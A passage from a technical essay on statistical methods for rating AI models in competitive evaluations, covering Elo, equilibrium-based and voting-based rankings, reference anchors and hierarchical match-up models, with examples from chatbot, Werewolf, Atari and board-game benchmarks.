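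With 40 games between A and C, the measured win rate would have a standard error of 8 percentage points, so luck would determine whether B tied for first or came last by a wide margin. Bootstrapping would at least reveal this problem, because B's rating would switch between the two values across resamples.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove a weaker form of stability. If no win rate changes much, the old equilibrium mix remains hard to beat, even if the new one is very different. This is useful for choosing a strong mix of players, but it doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

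### Games with more than two sides

When two managers have directly opposed interests, each gets the same average result in every equilibrium. This isn't guaranteed when there is a third participant or when interests partly coincide. For example, all drivers keeping left and all drivers keeping right are both equilibria, but keeping left is safe in the first and dangerous in the second. Ratings based on different equilibria can therefore disagree. Finding an equilibrium can also take far more computation in these cases.

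Tests of chatbots have this structure if the choice of prompt counts as a move. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, describe a game with three players:

- The king picks a model and scores between −1 and 1, depending on how strongly a judge prefers that model's answer to the rebel's.
- The rebel also picks a model and receives the opposite of the king's score, or −1 if both pick the same model.
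- The prompt player picks a prompt and scores more when the judge sees a bigger difference between the two answers.

A model's rating is how much the king's average score would change if the king switched from the equilibrium strategy to always picking that model. At an equilibrium, no such switch can raise that score, so the highest possible rating is again 0.

Liu and colleagues choose among equilibria by starting with players who pick evenly at random among the entries, then gradually making them respond more strongly to their scores. Clones can change which equilibrium this process reaches because they change its starting point. With one copy of A and nine of B, for example, the players start by picking B 90 percent of the time.

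Liu and colleagues fix this with a new measure of how evenly a mix is spread, which they call affinity entropy. It uses the similarity between each pair of options,

K = exp(−D/(2σ)²),

where D is the average squared difference between the two options' scores and σ sets how quickly similarity falls as D grows. Exact copies have a similarity of 1, and the measure treats them as one option. The process then starts with half the weight on A and half on the nine copies of B together.

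Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose a single equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of choices, one for each player. The distribution the mediator draws from is an equilibrium if no player would gain, on average, by ignoring the mediator and always making the same choice.

The deviation rating of a choice is the average gain from switching to it, which is zero or negative at equilibrium. The algorithm looks for an equilibrium that makes the largest of these gains as low as possible. It then fixes the ratings of the choices that keep this maximum from going lower and repeats the process for the rest. Several equilibria may fit the final ratings, but the ratings are unique. Adding a clone of a choice doesn't change the ratings, because it only repeats a condition that the equilibrium already had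 to meet. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.

Marris and colleagues also tested the effect of changing the mix of entrants. They generated players for a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same choice. When most of the players leaned towards paper, average scores favoured scissors, while the deviation ratings stayed equal. When they excluded players who mostly chose scissors, the cycle disappeared and the deviation ratings were no longer equal. Like Nash averaging, the method corrected for having too many players of one style but not for having none of another.

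### What chasing a rating does to models

Developers use ratings to decide which changes to keep, so a flawed rating can affect the models as well as their ranking. Liu and colleagues simulated this using models with separate skills. The prompts tested those skills in different proportions. In each round, they added a new model chosen to get the highest possible rating. In one version, they also added whichever of 64 candidate prompts best separated the models.

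Over 32 runs, models chosen for their Elo rating became steadily narrower in their skills. They improved most at whichever skill was most common in the original prompts, because that raised their average score fastest. Adding prompts that separated the models well made this worse, since the models already differed most in that skill. When the researchers used equilibrium ratings for both models and prompts, the focus moved from one skill to another and the models stayed more balanced.

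The simulation treats skills as independent and assumes that developers care only about the rating. Real developers also use other tests, and training a model in one skill often improves others, so the effect is probably weaker in practice.

### Results on chatbot data

Liu and colleagues then rated 17 language models on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts selected to separate strong models. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave eight verdicts on each pair of models for each prompt, about 544,000 in total. The equilibrium ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by one or two places.

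The Elo and equilibrium rankings diverged when the researchers added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen considerably after 250 copies, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. The guarantee covers only exact copies, though Liu and colleagues report that near copies caused only a gradual decline. Gemini's first place is weak evidence of quality, because Gemini was also the judge and may have preferred its own answers.

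When Liu and colleagues used a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first. Each gained most from comparisons with models in its own family. Similarly, in Arena votes, the stronger of two related models wins more often than their other results predict. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may release a model partly because it beats their own earlier or smaller ones.

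Deviation ratings also produced a tie when Marris and colleagues applied them to LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared first place. Each was strong on a different task, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. Marris and colleagues consider the tie appropriate, because ranking these models would require deciding which tasks matter most. An evaluator who has to choose one model still has to make that decision.

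### Equilibrium ratings for Werewolf

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used a version of this approach to rate eight models on 31,472 games of Werewolf. Each game had two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a Seer who learns one player's role each night, and a Doctor who can protect one player each night. An average over all games would give a model's results as an ordinary villager four times the weight of its results as the Seer.

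In their three-player game, one player picks a role and the other two each pick a model. The player whose model has the higher win rate in that role gains the difference, and the player who picked the role scores more when the difference is larger. The equilibrium therefore favours roles that separate the models well.

The researchers took two precautions against noise. They used the correlated equilibrium that spreads its weight most evenly, because a Nash equilibrium might have put all its weight on one role, and errors in a few win rates would then determine the ranking. They also replaced each difference in win rates with the probability that the first model was really better, given the sampling error, which moves uncertain comparisons towards 50 percent.

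| Model | Equilibrium rating | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.10% | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.36% | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.12% | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.31% | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −3.67% | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −5.23% | 50 |
| Grok 4 | −5.28% | 39 |
| GPT-5 mini | −6.78% | 0 |

Elo, the equilibrium ratings and two voting rules all rank the models in the same order. Elo and the equilibrium ratings differ only in spacing. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 9 percent of the whole range in Elo and 34 percent in the equilibrium ratings. Sonnet's weakness as the Seer may be part of the reason, since that role fills only one seat in eight and so has little influence on an average.

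Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the equilibrium method gave narrower error bars and separated the leading models better than two conventional rating systems did. It did not separate the two Grok models better, however. They are almost tied in the equilibrium ratings, with nearly identical error bars, but are 11 points apart in Elo.

These ratings still depend on who played, because the method starts from each model's win rate in each role, averaged over its teammates and opponents. Adding a clone would leave the ratings unchanged only if the clone played no games. If the organisers entered ten copies of GPT-5 mini, every model would meet weaker werewolves and villagers, and the win rates would change. Adding a model that was unusually good at spotting lies would also change them.

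### Treating games as voters

Lanctot and colleagues propose combining results with voting rules, treating each game or task as a voter that ranks the models as candidates. Scores on different tasks then don't have to share a scale, because only the order of the models within each task counts.

In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. Suppose three models compete in five events. C beats A in three events and B in three, while A beats B in four. C is the Condorcet winner, but Elo rates A and C equally because each has six pairwise wins in total. A's larger margin over B makes up for its loss to C.

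Some voting rules are consistent across groups, meaning that a candidate who wins in each of two separate groups of voters also wins when the groups vote together.

| Voting rule | Condorcet winner always first | Clone-invariant | Consistent across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda (points for each place in a ranking) | no | no | yes |
| Copeland (number of opponents beaten) | yes | no | no |
| Kemeny-Young (ranking with fewest disagreements with the votes) | yes | no | no |
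| Ranked pairs (largest head-to-head margins settled first) | yes | yes | no |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes | yes |

A maximal lottery is another Nash equilibrium, but it uses the number of voters who prefer one model minus the number who prefer the other, instead of log-odds. Lanctot and colleagues extend it to a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the process with the remaining models. Models that win in the same round cannot be clearly ordered from the votes, so they are ranked as a group.

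A Condorcet winner keeps first place when other entrants are removed, because it still beats everyone who remains. Adding an entrant can displace it only if the newcomer beats or ties with it head to head, as an opponent trained to beat the leading model is meant to do.

The Kemeny-Young rule is hard to compute for large pools because the number of possible rankings grows so fast. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, approximate it by giving each model a rating θ. For every vote that places a above b, the method adds a penalty of

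1 / (1 + e^((θ_a − θ_b)/τ)),

where τ sets how sharply the penalty changes, and then looks for the ratings with the lowest total. The penalty is near 0 when the ratings clearly agree with the vote and near 1 when they clearly disagree. In a Bradley-Terry fit, by contrast, the penalty for an upset keeps growing with the rating gap, so one loss to a very weak model can matter a great deal. The researchers prove that their method puts a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one.

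They also tested it on incomplete data. In simulated tournaments, it came closer to the true ranking than the other methods when at least 59 percent of the data was missing. On 31,049 human games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and conquest, it predicted the order of players in held-out games better than Elo and the other voting rules tested. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the method to combine rankings from 19 games. Sixteen candidates can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, too many to check one by one.

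Voting rules discard the margins within each task. A defence that comes first against one type of attack gets the same vote whether it blocks 51 percent of those attacks or 99 percent. This makes the results less sensitive to scoring, but it can hide the difference that matters most for safety.

### Judging models on a few tasks

Balduzzi and colleagues also applied Nash averaging to tests without direct opponents, by setting up a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks the task on which it will do worst. They used published scores for 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games. The human baseline tied for first, and they concluded that programs had appeared better than humans because the collection favoured games that suited programs.

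Lanctot and colleagues object that this approach may ignore most of the evidence. When they ran it on eight programs and 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and four programs tied for first. When they added a human and a program that acted at random, four games again received weight, but only Breakout was among the original four. The human also replaced one of the four programs in the tie for first. The new entrants were not clones, so clone invariance did not prevent this change.

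The effect was similar on AgentBench, which tests language models on eight practical tasks. The equilibrium put 86.5 percent of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first, and the rest on household tasks. GPT-4 therefore tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo under the equilibrium method, while all the voting rules ranked GPT-4 first.

Few users spend most of their time asking a model to shop online, so this ranking is weak evidence of how useful the models are. The ranking would make more sense if an adversary could choose the task. In the earlier example, defender X resists 90 percent of one kind of attack and 40 percent of another, while defender Y resists 70 percent of both. At equilibrium, the developer always picks Y, however many copies of either attack the organisers enter. But a third kind of attack that only X could resist might reverse the choice.

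The two approaches also treat repeated tasks differently. Under Nash averaging, ten copies of a task count as one. Liu and colleagues see this as protection against people who flood a site with similar prompts, but Lanctot and colleagues see it as a drawback, because an evaluator may want an important task to count more. Under a voting rule, the evaluator can give that task more votes. The better approach depends on why the task is repeated. A thousand similar questions could reflect what users need, or they could come from someone trying to raise one model's score.

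Maximal lotteries have a related problem. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found that these lotteries are very sensitive to differences between users' preferences and can favour models that do badly on particular tasks or for particular groups. Their robust lotteries maximise the worst-case result over plausible changes in the preference data, and gave more reliable win rates across users on large datasets. The worst-case guarantee depends on which changes the evaluator considers plausible.

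### A separate equilibrium for each context

Evaluators can also stop looking for one overall ranking. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, September 2026) describes NashEval, which learns a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a group of users. The models with positive weight in an equilibrium are the winners for that context.

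The main difficulty is that voters usually compare only a few of the models on any one prompt. NashEval first predicts the missing results from the context. It then corrects these predictions using its errors on the comparisons that voters did make, giving more weight to comparisons that were unlikely to appear in the data. A neural network learns to predict the equilibrium directly, so NashEval doesn't have to solve a new game for each prompt.

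The researchers tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a benchmark for choosing which model should answer a prompt. They measured exploitability, the average margin by which the best possible reply beats the method's choice, so a score of zero would mean that no reply beats it on average.

| Method | Exploitability on RouterBench | Exploitability for driving agents |
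|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Bradley-Terry by context, with a similar correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| Bradley-Terry by context, without it | 0.401 | 0.232 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

NashEval did best on both tests, but its advantage on RouterBench was small. Its exploitability there was 0.380, which means that, ignoring ties, the best reply to it would win 69 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent against a single maximal lottery. The advantage was clearer on the driving test, which had only five agents.

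Ma and colleagues write that NashEval also beat every other method head to head, but their RouterBench figures show one exception. The uncorrected Bradley-Terry method beat NashEval by 0.014, several times the reported error. A method can be harder to exploit and still lose to a particular rival. Robust lotteries scored the same as ordinary maximal lotteries on both tests.

Contexts could be useful in safety tests, for example to find which defence works best against each type of attack. But NashEval can only estimate missing comparisons for contexts and models that resemble those in its data. It assumes that every comparison it needs had some chance of appearing in that data, and a new kind of attacker violates this assumption.

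### When plain Elo is good enough

The methods often agree. They produced the same order on Werewolf, and only a few models moved on Arena-Hard. In the Atari data with eight programs, Elo and all nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked Rainbow first. When the competitors in a pool differ greatly in general ability, a more complicated method has little to correct.

Simple methods also need less data, which helps explain why Elo predicted so well in the tests by Tang and colleagues. The exception among their eight datasets was the card game Hearthstone, with 27 entrants and about 4,600 games each. A method that gives each entrant several numbers had an average prediction error of 0.6847 on that dataset, compared with 0.6898 for Elo.

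Balduzzi and colleagues introduced an early version of that method, called multidimensional Elo, which is not clone-invariant either. For the cycle of three Go programs, it gave win rates of 72, 98 and 55 percent, compared with actual rates of 70, 100 and 60 percent. Elo had predicted the wrong winner in two of those match-ups. Multidimensional Elo can therefore represent a cycle, but the researchers had fitted it to these same results, so they don't show that it would predict new games as well.

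Tang and colleagues also found that methods with better predictions usually ordered pairs of players more accurately. This is good evidence for using Elo on large, sparse sets of games. It is weaker evidence for using Elo in a small safety test where a few opponents have unusual strengths, because good average predictions can hide a consistent error in one match-up. Equilibrium methods put more weight on such match-ups, but they need an accurate win rate for each one. For this reason, Marris and colleagues could not use Chatbot Arena data, which has answers from only two models for each prompt. Their method needs results for all the models.

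## Fixed reference opponents and hierarchical models

Equilibrium ratings still depend on which models took part. Organisers can add fixed reference opponents, called anchors, to make ratings from different dates comparable. They can also fit a hierarchical model to estimate how much an AI model's rating might change against opponents it has not met.

### How an anchor links tournaments

Match results determine only the gaps between ratings, so every fit needs one extra rule to set their overall level. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the ratings sum to zero. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) fixes the score of one model. Within a single tournament, the choice of rule does not change the ranking or the gaps.

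If the average rating is held constant, an unchanged model's rating falls as stronger models join the pool. Entering the same unchanged player every year and holding its rating constant instead prevents this, provided results are additive. Additive means that the rating gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Human chess has no such fixed player, which is one reason its ratings can drift.

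*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) uses a rating scale with no fixed point. It rates a solver, which diagnoses database faults, against a generator, which creates them. A rating of 1500 means the two are currently even. Because the generator adapts to the solver, the solver could improve steadily and stay at 1500. For ordinary comparisons between models, the paper uses a frozen set of tasks.

An anchor also changes how to read the error bars. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues set DeepSeek V3.2 to 0 on their chess scale, so its published interval runs from 0 to 0. The interval for the next weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, runs from 50 to 211. DeepSeek's strength is no better known than Haiku's, but the uncertainty about it appears in the other models' intervals instead. The intervals for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both include this shared uncertainty, so their overlap makes the gap between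 the two models look less certain than it is.

The anchor has to remain available. Companies withdraw old models, which Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list as an unsolved problem because it can break the chain of games linking old and new entrants. Plomecka and colleagues spread the risk by anchoring to the average of a group of unchanged models. A scripted program avoids the problem, since organisers can keep a copy and run it indefinitely.

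### Random, scripted and search-based players

The simplest reference player picks its moves at random. For their social games, He and colleagues added one and set its rating to 1000. In each two-player or team game, every model played 15 matches against a side controlled entirely by the random player. In games where everyone plays individually, the random player took only one seat, so that the language models in the other seats could still negotiate and vote normally.

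The table shows how far above the random player the models finished, in Elo points.

| Type of game | Median model | GPT-5-mini | Lowest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | +205 | +312 | +30 |
| Social strategy | +121 | +234 | +68 |
| Economic | +99 | +278 | +67 |
| Bluffing | +32 | +125 | −3 |
| Matrix | +10 | +137 | −97 |
| All 18 competitive games | +125 | +244 | +44 |

He and colleagues needed the random player to know that two models played the matrix games clearly worse than chance. In rock-paper-scissors and in the Minority Game, where players try to pick the less popular option, random play is an equilibrium, so no strategy can beat it by much. The medians of 205 and 10 therefore do not mean that the models are far more skilled at hidden-role games.

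Random play also helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of skill. When every player in Chameleon moves at random, the Chameleon's side has a 200-point advantage. The language models add another 138 points on average. Resistance is balanced under random play, so the Spies' advantage in the tournament came from how the models played.

He and colleagues warn that the random player's results depend on which other players are in the game and on how it samples moves. Their random player chooses a type of action first and then a variant of it. A player that chose evenly among all variants would take some types of action more often and might be stronger or weaker.

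In chess, organisers can use programs of known strength. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues matched their models against several skill levels of the chess engine Stockfish, then used published engine ratings from the CCRL list to estimate the models' ratings on the same scale. Suppose a model scores 60 percent against a level rated 1500 and 30 percent against one rated 1800. The first result implies a rating of 1570 and the second a rating of 1653, so the model's rating is probably around 1600. Using several levels also helps to test additivity, because a large disagreement between the implied ratings would be evidence against it.

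Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe this calibration as approximate and less reliable outside the engines' range. A model that loses every game to the weakest level could be slightly weaker than that level or hopeless at chess.

In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three reference players on ten strategy board games such as Azul and Brass: Birmingham. One moved at random, one followed simple scripted rules, and one searched ahead with ISMCTS, a method designed for games with hidden information. Each played six three-player matches per game against pairs of language-model agents. The random player finished ahead of 0.8 percent of its opponents, the scripted player 10 percent and the search player 44.6 percent.

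The search player's average would place it near the middle of the 12 agents in the main study, but its results varied greatly between games. In Brass it finished ahead of 83.3 percent of its opponents, a higher share than all but one of the agents. In Wingspan it finished ahead of none, while the worst agent finished ahead of 16.7 percent. These figures are rough, with only 12 comparisons per game, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. An agent with the same overall rating as the search player could therefore be excellent at Brass and terrible at Wingspan, and a rating relative to this player has a clear meaning only within one game.

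### What an anchor cannot fix

An anchor shifts every rating by the same amount and doesn't change the gaps between them, so it cannot remove a cycle. In the 75 percent cycle with a second copy of C, B is rated 88 points above A whichever player is the anchor, although A wins three quarters of its games against B.

Each game against an anchor much weaker or stronger than the models provides very little information. Measuring a rating gap with a standard error of about 35 points takes roughly 100 games if the two players are equal, 300 if they are 400 points apart, 2,550 at 800 points and 25,000 at 1,200. Zhang and colleagues' random player won one of 120 comparisons, which corresponds to a rating about 830 points below the agents. One more win would have reduced this gap to about 710.

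Organisers can link a weak anchor to strong models through the players in between. On the chess scale, Gemini 3 Pro is 1,325 points above DeepSeek V3.2, so DeepSeek should score about 0.05 percent against it, and their 40 games give almost no information about the size of the gap. The estimate of the gap therefore depends on a chain of closer match-ups, which assumes that results are additive.

### A hierarchical model with match-up terms

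The Bradley-Terry model treats every departure from additivity as chance. A hierarchical model gives these departures their own term:

log-odds that i beats j in game g = (a_i − a_j) + (b_ig − b_jg) + m_ijg.

Here a is an AI model's overall strength, and b is how much better or worse it is at game g than its overall strength suggests. The match-up term m is any further advantage i has over j in particular, which is an equal disadvantage for j. The statistical model is called hierarchical because it assumes that the match-up terms come from a common distribution, usually normal with mean zero and standard deviation τ (tau). Results within each game are additive when τ is zero, but when τ is large, knowing two players' strengths is of little use for predicting who wins.

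Estimating every match-up separately would mean treating a lucky streak as a real advantage, while ignoring match-ups would mean treating a real advantage as luck. The hierarchical model compromises by partial pooling, which keeps only part of each observed departure. For a typical pair, the share it keeps is

τ² / (τ² + s²),

where s is the standard error of the departure. For two evenly matched players, s is about 2/√n in log-odds after n games.

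Suppose τ is 0.5, the strengths predict an even match, and A wins 65 percent of 40 games against B. This result departs from the prediction by 108 Elo points, and the model keeps 71 percent of that departure, or 77 points. It would keep 20 percent of the same departure after 4 games and 96 percent after 400.

Pooling also helps when a model has no results for a game. For example, the strongest newcomers joined Game Arena without poker results, and a hierarchical model could have estimated their poker strength from their overall strength. The estimates would have had wide error bars, reflecting how much other models' poker results differ from their overall results.

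He and colleagues use a simple form of pooling in their ordinary ratings: a penalty that pulls each rating towards 1000. The penalty has more effect when there are fewer games, so ratings for single games stay closer to 1000 than overall ratings do. They set the penalty's strength in advance, whereas a full hierarchical model estimates it from the data.

### Estimating the spread of match-up effects

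After a single game, nobody can tell whether the winner was lucky or had a particular advantage over that opponent. Repeated games between the same pair make it possible to distinguish the two, because the typical effect of luck is predictable. Over 40 games, luck alone produces departures of about 0.32 log-odds. If the observed departures are typically larger, the excess estimates τ.

Wen and colleagues tested five attack methods against SmoothLLM and MAGIC, and their results provide a rough example. If results were additive, the log-odds gap between the two defences would be the same for all five methods, apart from chance. Its standard deviation across the methods was 0.70. Removing the sampling error and accounting for the two match-up terms in each gap gives a τ of about 0.48, or 83 Elo points. With only five methods, though, the data fit any value from about 50 to 250 points.

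Tournaments often have too few matches per pair to estimate τ well. Suppose ten models play a game in which each pair meets 40 times, and the true τ is 0.5, so τ² is 0.25. The standard error of the estimated τ² would be about 0.08, which is small enough to show that match-ups matter. With six matches per pair, as in most of the two-sided games of He and colleagues, it would be about 0.22, which is too large to rule out a τ of zero. If τ were the same in all ten of their competitive games with six matches per pair, combining those games would reduce the standard error to about 0.07.

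### Why more games stop helping

Suppose τ is 0.5 log-odds, or 87 Elo points, and a model plays nine opponents of known strength equally often. Its rating reflects its own strength plus the average of nine match-up terms, which has a standard deviation of 87/√9, or 29 points. Playing more games makes the estimate of each match-up more precise, but the nine opponents stay the same, so predictions from the rating about other opponents remain uncertain by about 29 points.

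The table adds ordinary sampling error to this figure. It shows the standard error in Elo points when a model splits its games evenly among its opponents.

| Opponents | 360 games in total | 3,600 games in total | Unlimited games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 34 | 30 | 29 |
| 36 | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 9 |

A model that plays 36 opponents ten times each gets a more reliable rating than one that plays nine opponents 400 times each, even though it plays a tenth as many games. The usual error bars would suggest the opposite, because a bootstrap over games treats the opponents as fixed. For the model with nine opponents, the usual standard error would be about 6 points, while the real uncertainty in its rating against new opponents is 30 points.

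The gap between two models is even less certain. If both play the same nine opponents, their match-up terms are independent under this statistical model, so the gap has a standard error of at least 41 points. A 50-point lead could easily disappear against a different set of nine opponents.

The additional opponents must also differ from one another and from the original nine. Adding 27 clones of the nine models leaves the uncertainty at 29 points, because the pool still has only nine distinct sets of strengths and weaknesses. Related models are a milder case. Suppose half the variance of the match-up terms comes from traits that every opponent in the pool shares, for example because one company trained them all. Against opponents without those traits, the rating would be uncertain by at least 61 points, however many of that company's models took part.

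Someone who only wants to know how the model does against the nine opponents in the pool can ignore all of this, because running more games is enough to find out.

If a new model plays only one reference opponent, its rating includes the whole match-up effect and is uncertain by 87 points. With 15 varied reference opponents, the uncertainty falls to 22 points.

### Multidimensional ratings

A match-up term describes how much a result might differ from the prediction, but its best estimate is zero for a pair that has never met. Some models try to predict these differences by giving each player several numbers.

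In multidimensional Elo, Balduzzi and colleagues give each player a rating r and, in the simplest version, two more numbers, x and y. The log-odds that i beats j are

r_i − r_j + x_i y_j − y_i x_j.

Each player's x and y can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface. The extra terms are zero when two players' arrows point in the same direction and largest when they are at right angles. If all three players have equal ratings, arrows of length 1.13 spaced 120 degrees apart reproduce the 75 percent cycle.

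On the win rates of eight Go programs, the extra numbers reduced the average log loss, a measure of prediction error, from 1.41 to 1.27. The typical error in a predicted win rate fell from about 11 percentage points to 5. But the method fitted three numbers per program to only 28 win rates, so some of this improvement would appear even if the true results were additive.

The blade-chest model gives each player a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence, both points in d-dimensional space. A player has an extra advantage if its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) shows how two dimensions can represent rock-paper-scissors, with each player's blade at the same point as the chest of the player it beats.

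*A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) calls the blade-chest model the state of the art for predicting intransitive results. But the model needs a lot of data. The baseball paper counts 2d(n − 1) free parameters for n players in d dimensions, or 152 for 39 models in two dimensions, compared with 38 for Bradley-Terry. According to *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), researchers know very little about how many dimensions to use.

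### Extended Bradley-Terry models in language-model research

Several recent studies of language models extend Bradley-Terry with parameters for differences between judges or preferences. In *am-ELO*, the log-odds that annotator k prefers model i to model j are θ_k(R_i − R_j), where θ_k measures how closely that annotator's votes follow the overall ranking. An annotator with a negative θ_k tends to vote for the lower-rated model. In simulations, the method cut the inconsistency of the ratings to 30 percent of its level under the traditional Elo update. *am-ELO* cannot represent a cycle between models, because every annotator with a positive θ_k favours the higher-rated model in any pair.

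*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) presents a dataset for testing language models on mental healthcare and uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model to combine clinicians' judgements. Fitting a separate model to each question risked treating the quirks of a few annotators as real differences, so the hierarchical model includes parameters for each annotator.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) comes closer to representing cycles. It describes language models' choices between items with a mixture of several Bradley-Terry orderings instead of one. Such a mixture can produce a cycle, as in the earlier example of a judge who ranks three models differently on code, history and poetry. The paper also treats a share α of the choices as coin flips, so even the best item loses at least α/2 of the time.

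### What a hierarchical model assumes

With few opponents, the estimate of τ depends heavily on the prior, which is the range of values the evaluator considers plausible before seeing the data. In the example with five attack methods, two evaluators with the same results would get very different error bars if one chose a prior that favours values near 50 points and the other chose one that favours values near 200. Reporting the ratings under two or three priors would show readers how much the choice of prior affects them.

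The model also assumes that match-up terms are normally distributed, and an opponent trained to beat a particular system can violate this assumption badly. The Go adversary won 97.3 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Even if the two had equal general strength, this would imply a match-up term of 3.6 log-odds, about seven times a τ of 0.5. A model fitted to ordinary Go programs would have given such a result a probability near zero. A distribution with heavier tails would allow for rare extreme match-ups, but ordinary games provide little evidence about how rare they are.

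The 29-point figure also depends on the opponents in the pool being like a random sample of those the model will face later. Organisers usually choose opponents because they are popular, new or cheap to run. A pool chosen this way may be reasonable for predicting results against next month's popular models, but it is a poor basis for predicting results against attackers who study the model first, and a wider error bar does not correct for that.

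### Checks that need no new games

Evaluators can learn a lot about the effect of opponents without fitting a hierarchical model. The most useful step is to publish the full payoff matrix, with the number of games for each pair. Readers can then recalculate the ratings with other weights or look up results against the opponents they care about. The matrix should use the same measure as the ranking. The poker matrix of Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues uses a different measure from their ranking.

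Another check is to refit the ratings with each opponent left out in turn. This would reveal the error in the game of X, Y and Z, where removing Z puts X back in first place. Each refit takes seconds once the games are recorded.

Small rating changes in these refits can still add up to a much larger uncertainty. With nine opponents and a τ of 87 points, leaving out one opponent typically moves a rating by only about 10 points, yet the rating is uncertain by 29 points. The jackknife, a standard method, converts the changes into this uncertainty by squaring them, adding them up, multiplying the sum by 8/9 (for nine opponents), and taking the square root. If each pair has played only a few games, part of the result will be sampling error.

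The method also works for games. Zhang and colleagues ranked their agents on nine games and checked the order on the tenth. On average, the ranking correctly predicted the better of two agents 83.9 percent of the time, though its accuracy clearly differed between games.

Evaluators can also publish a separate rating for each type of opponent. He and colleagues rated each model separately against the top three, middle four and bottom three models in their pool. They found that the ratings changed by only 8 points on average and concluded that a model's rating depends little on which opponents it faces.

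That conclusion holds for the overall rating but may not hold within each game. If match-up effects were independent across the 18 games, a spread of 88 points in each game would shrink to about 21 points overall, and splitting the opponents into three groups would then change ratings by about 8 points. Sampling error probably explains much of the observed change, so the true spread is likely smaller. Even so, the check cannot rule out sizeable effects in a single game.

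Grouping opponents by strength can also miss differences in style. A deception test could instead report separate results for suspicious and trusting crewmates, and an attack test could separate readable attacks from strings of nonsense characters. Evaluators should choose the groups before they see the results, because if they try enough groupings, some will show a difference by chance.

Reports should also include games between copies of the same model where the rules allow it. In games that He and colleagues ran outside their tournament, GPT-5-mini's werewolves won 37 percent of the time against villagers played by GPT-5-mini, compared with 89 percent against the other models in the tournament. Much of the difference may reflect how well GPT-5-mini plays as a villager, which an additive rating could account for, but readers could not check this without such games.
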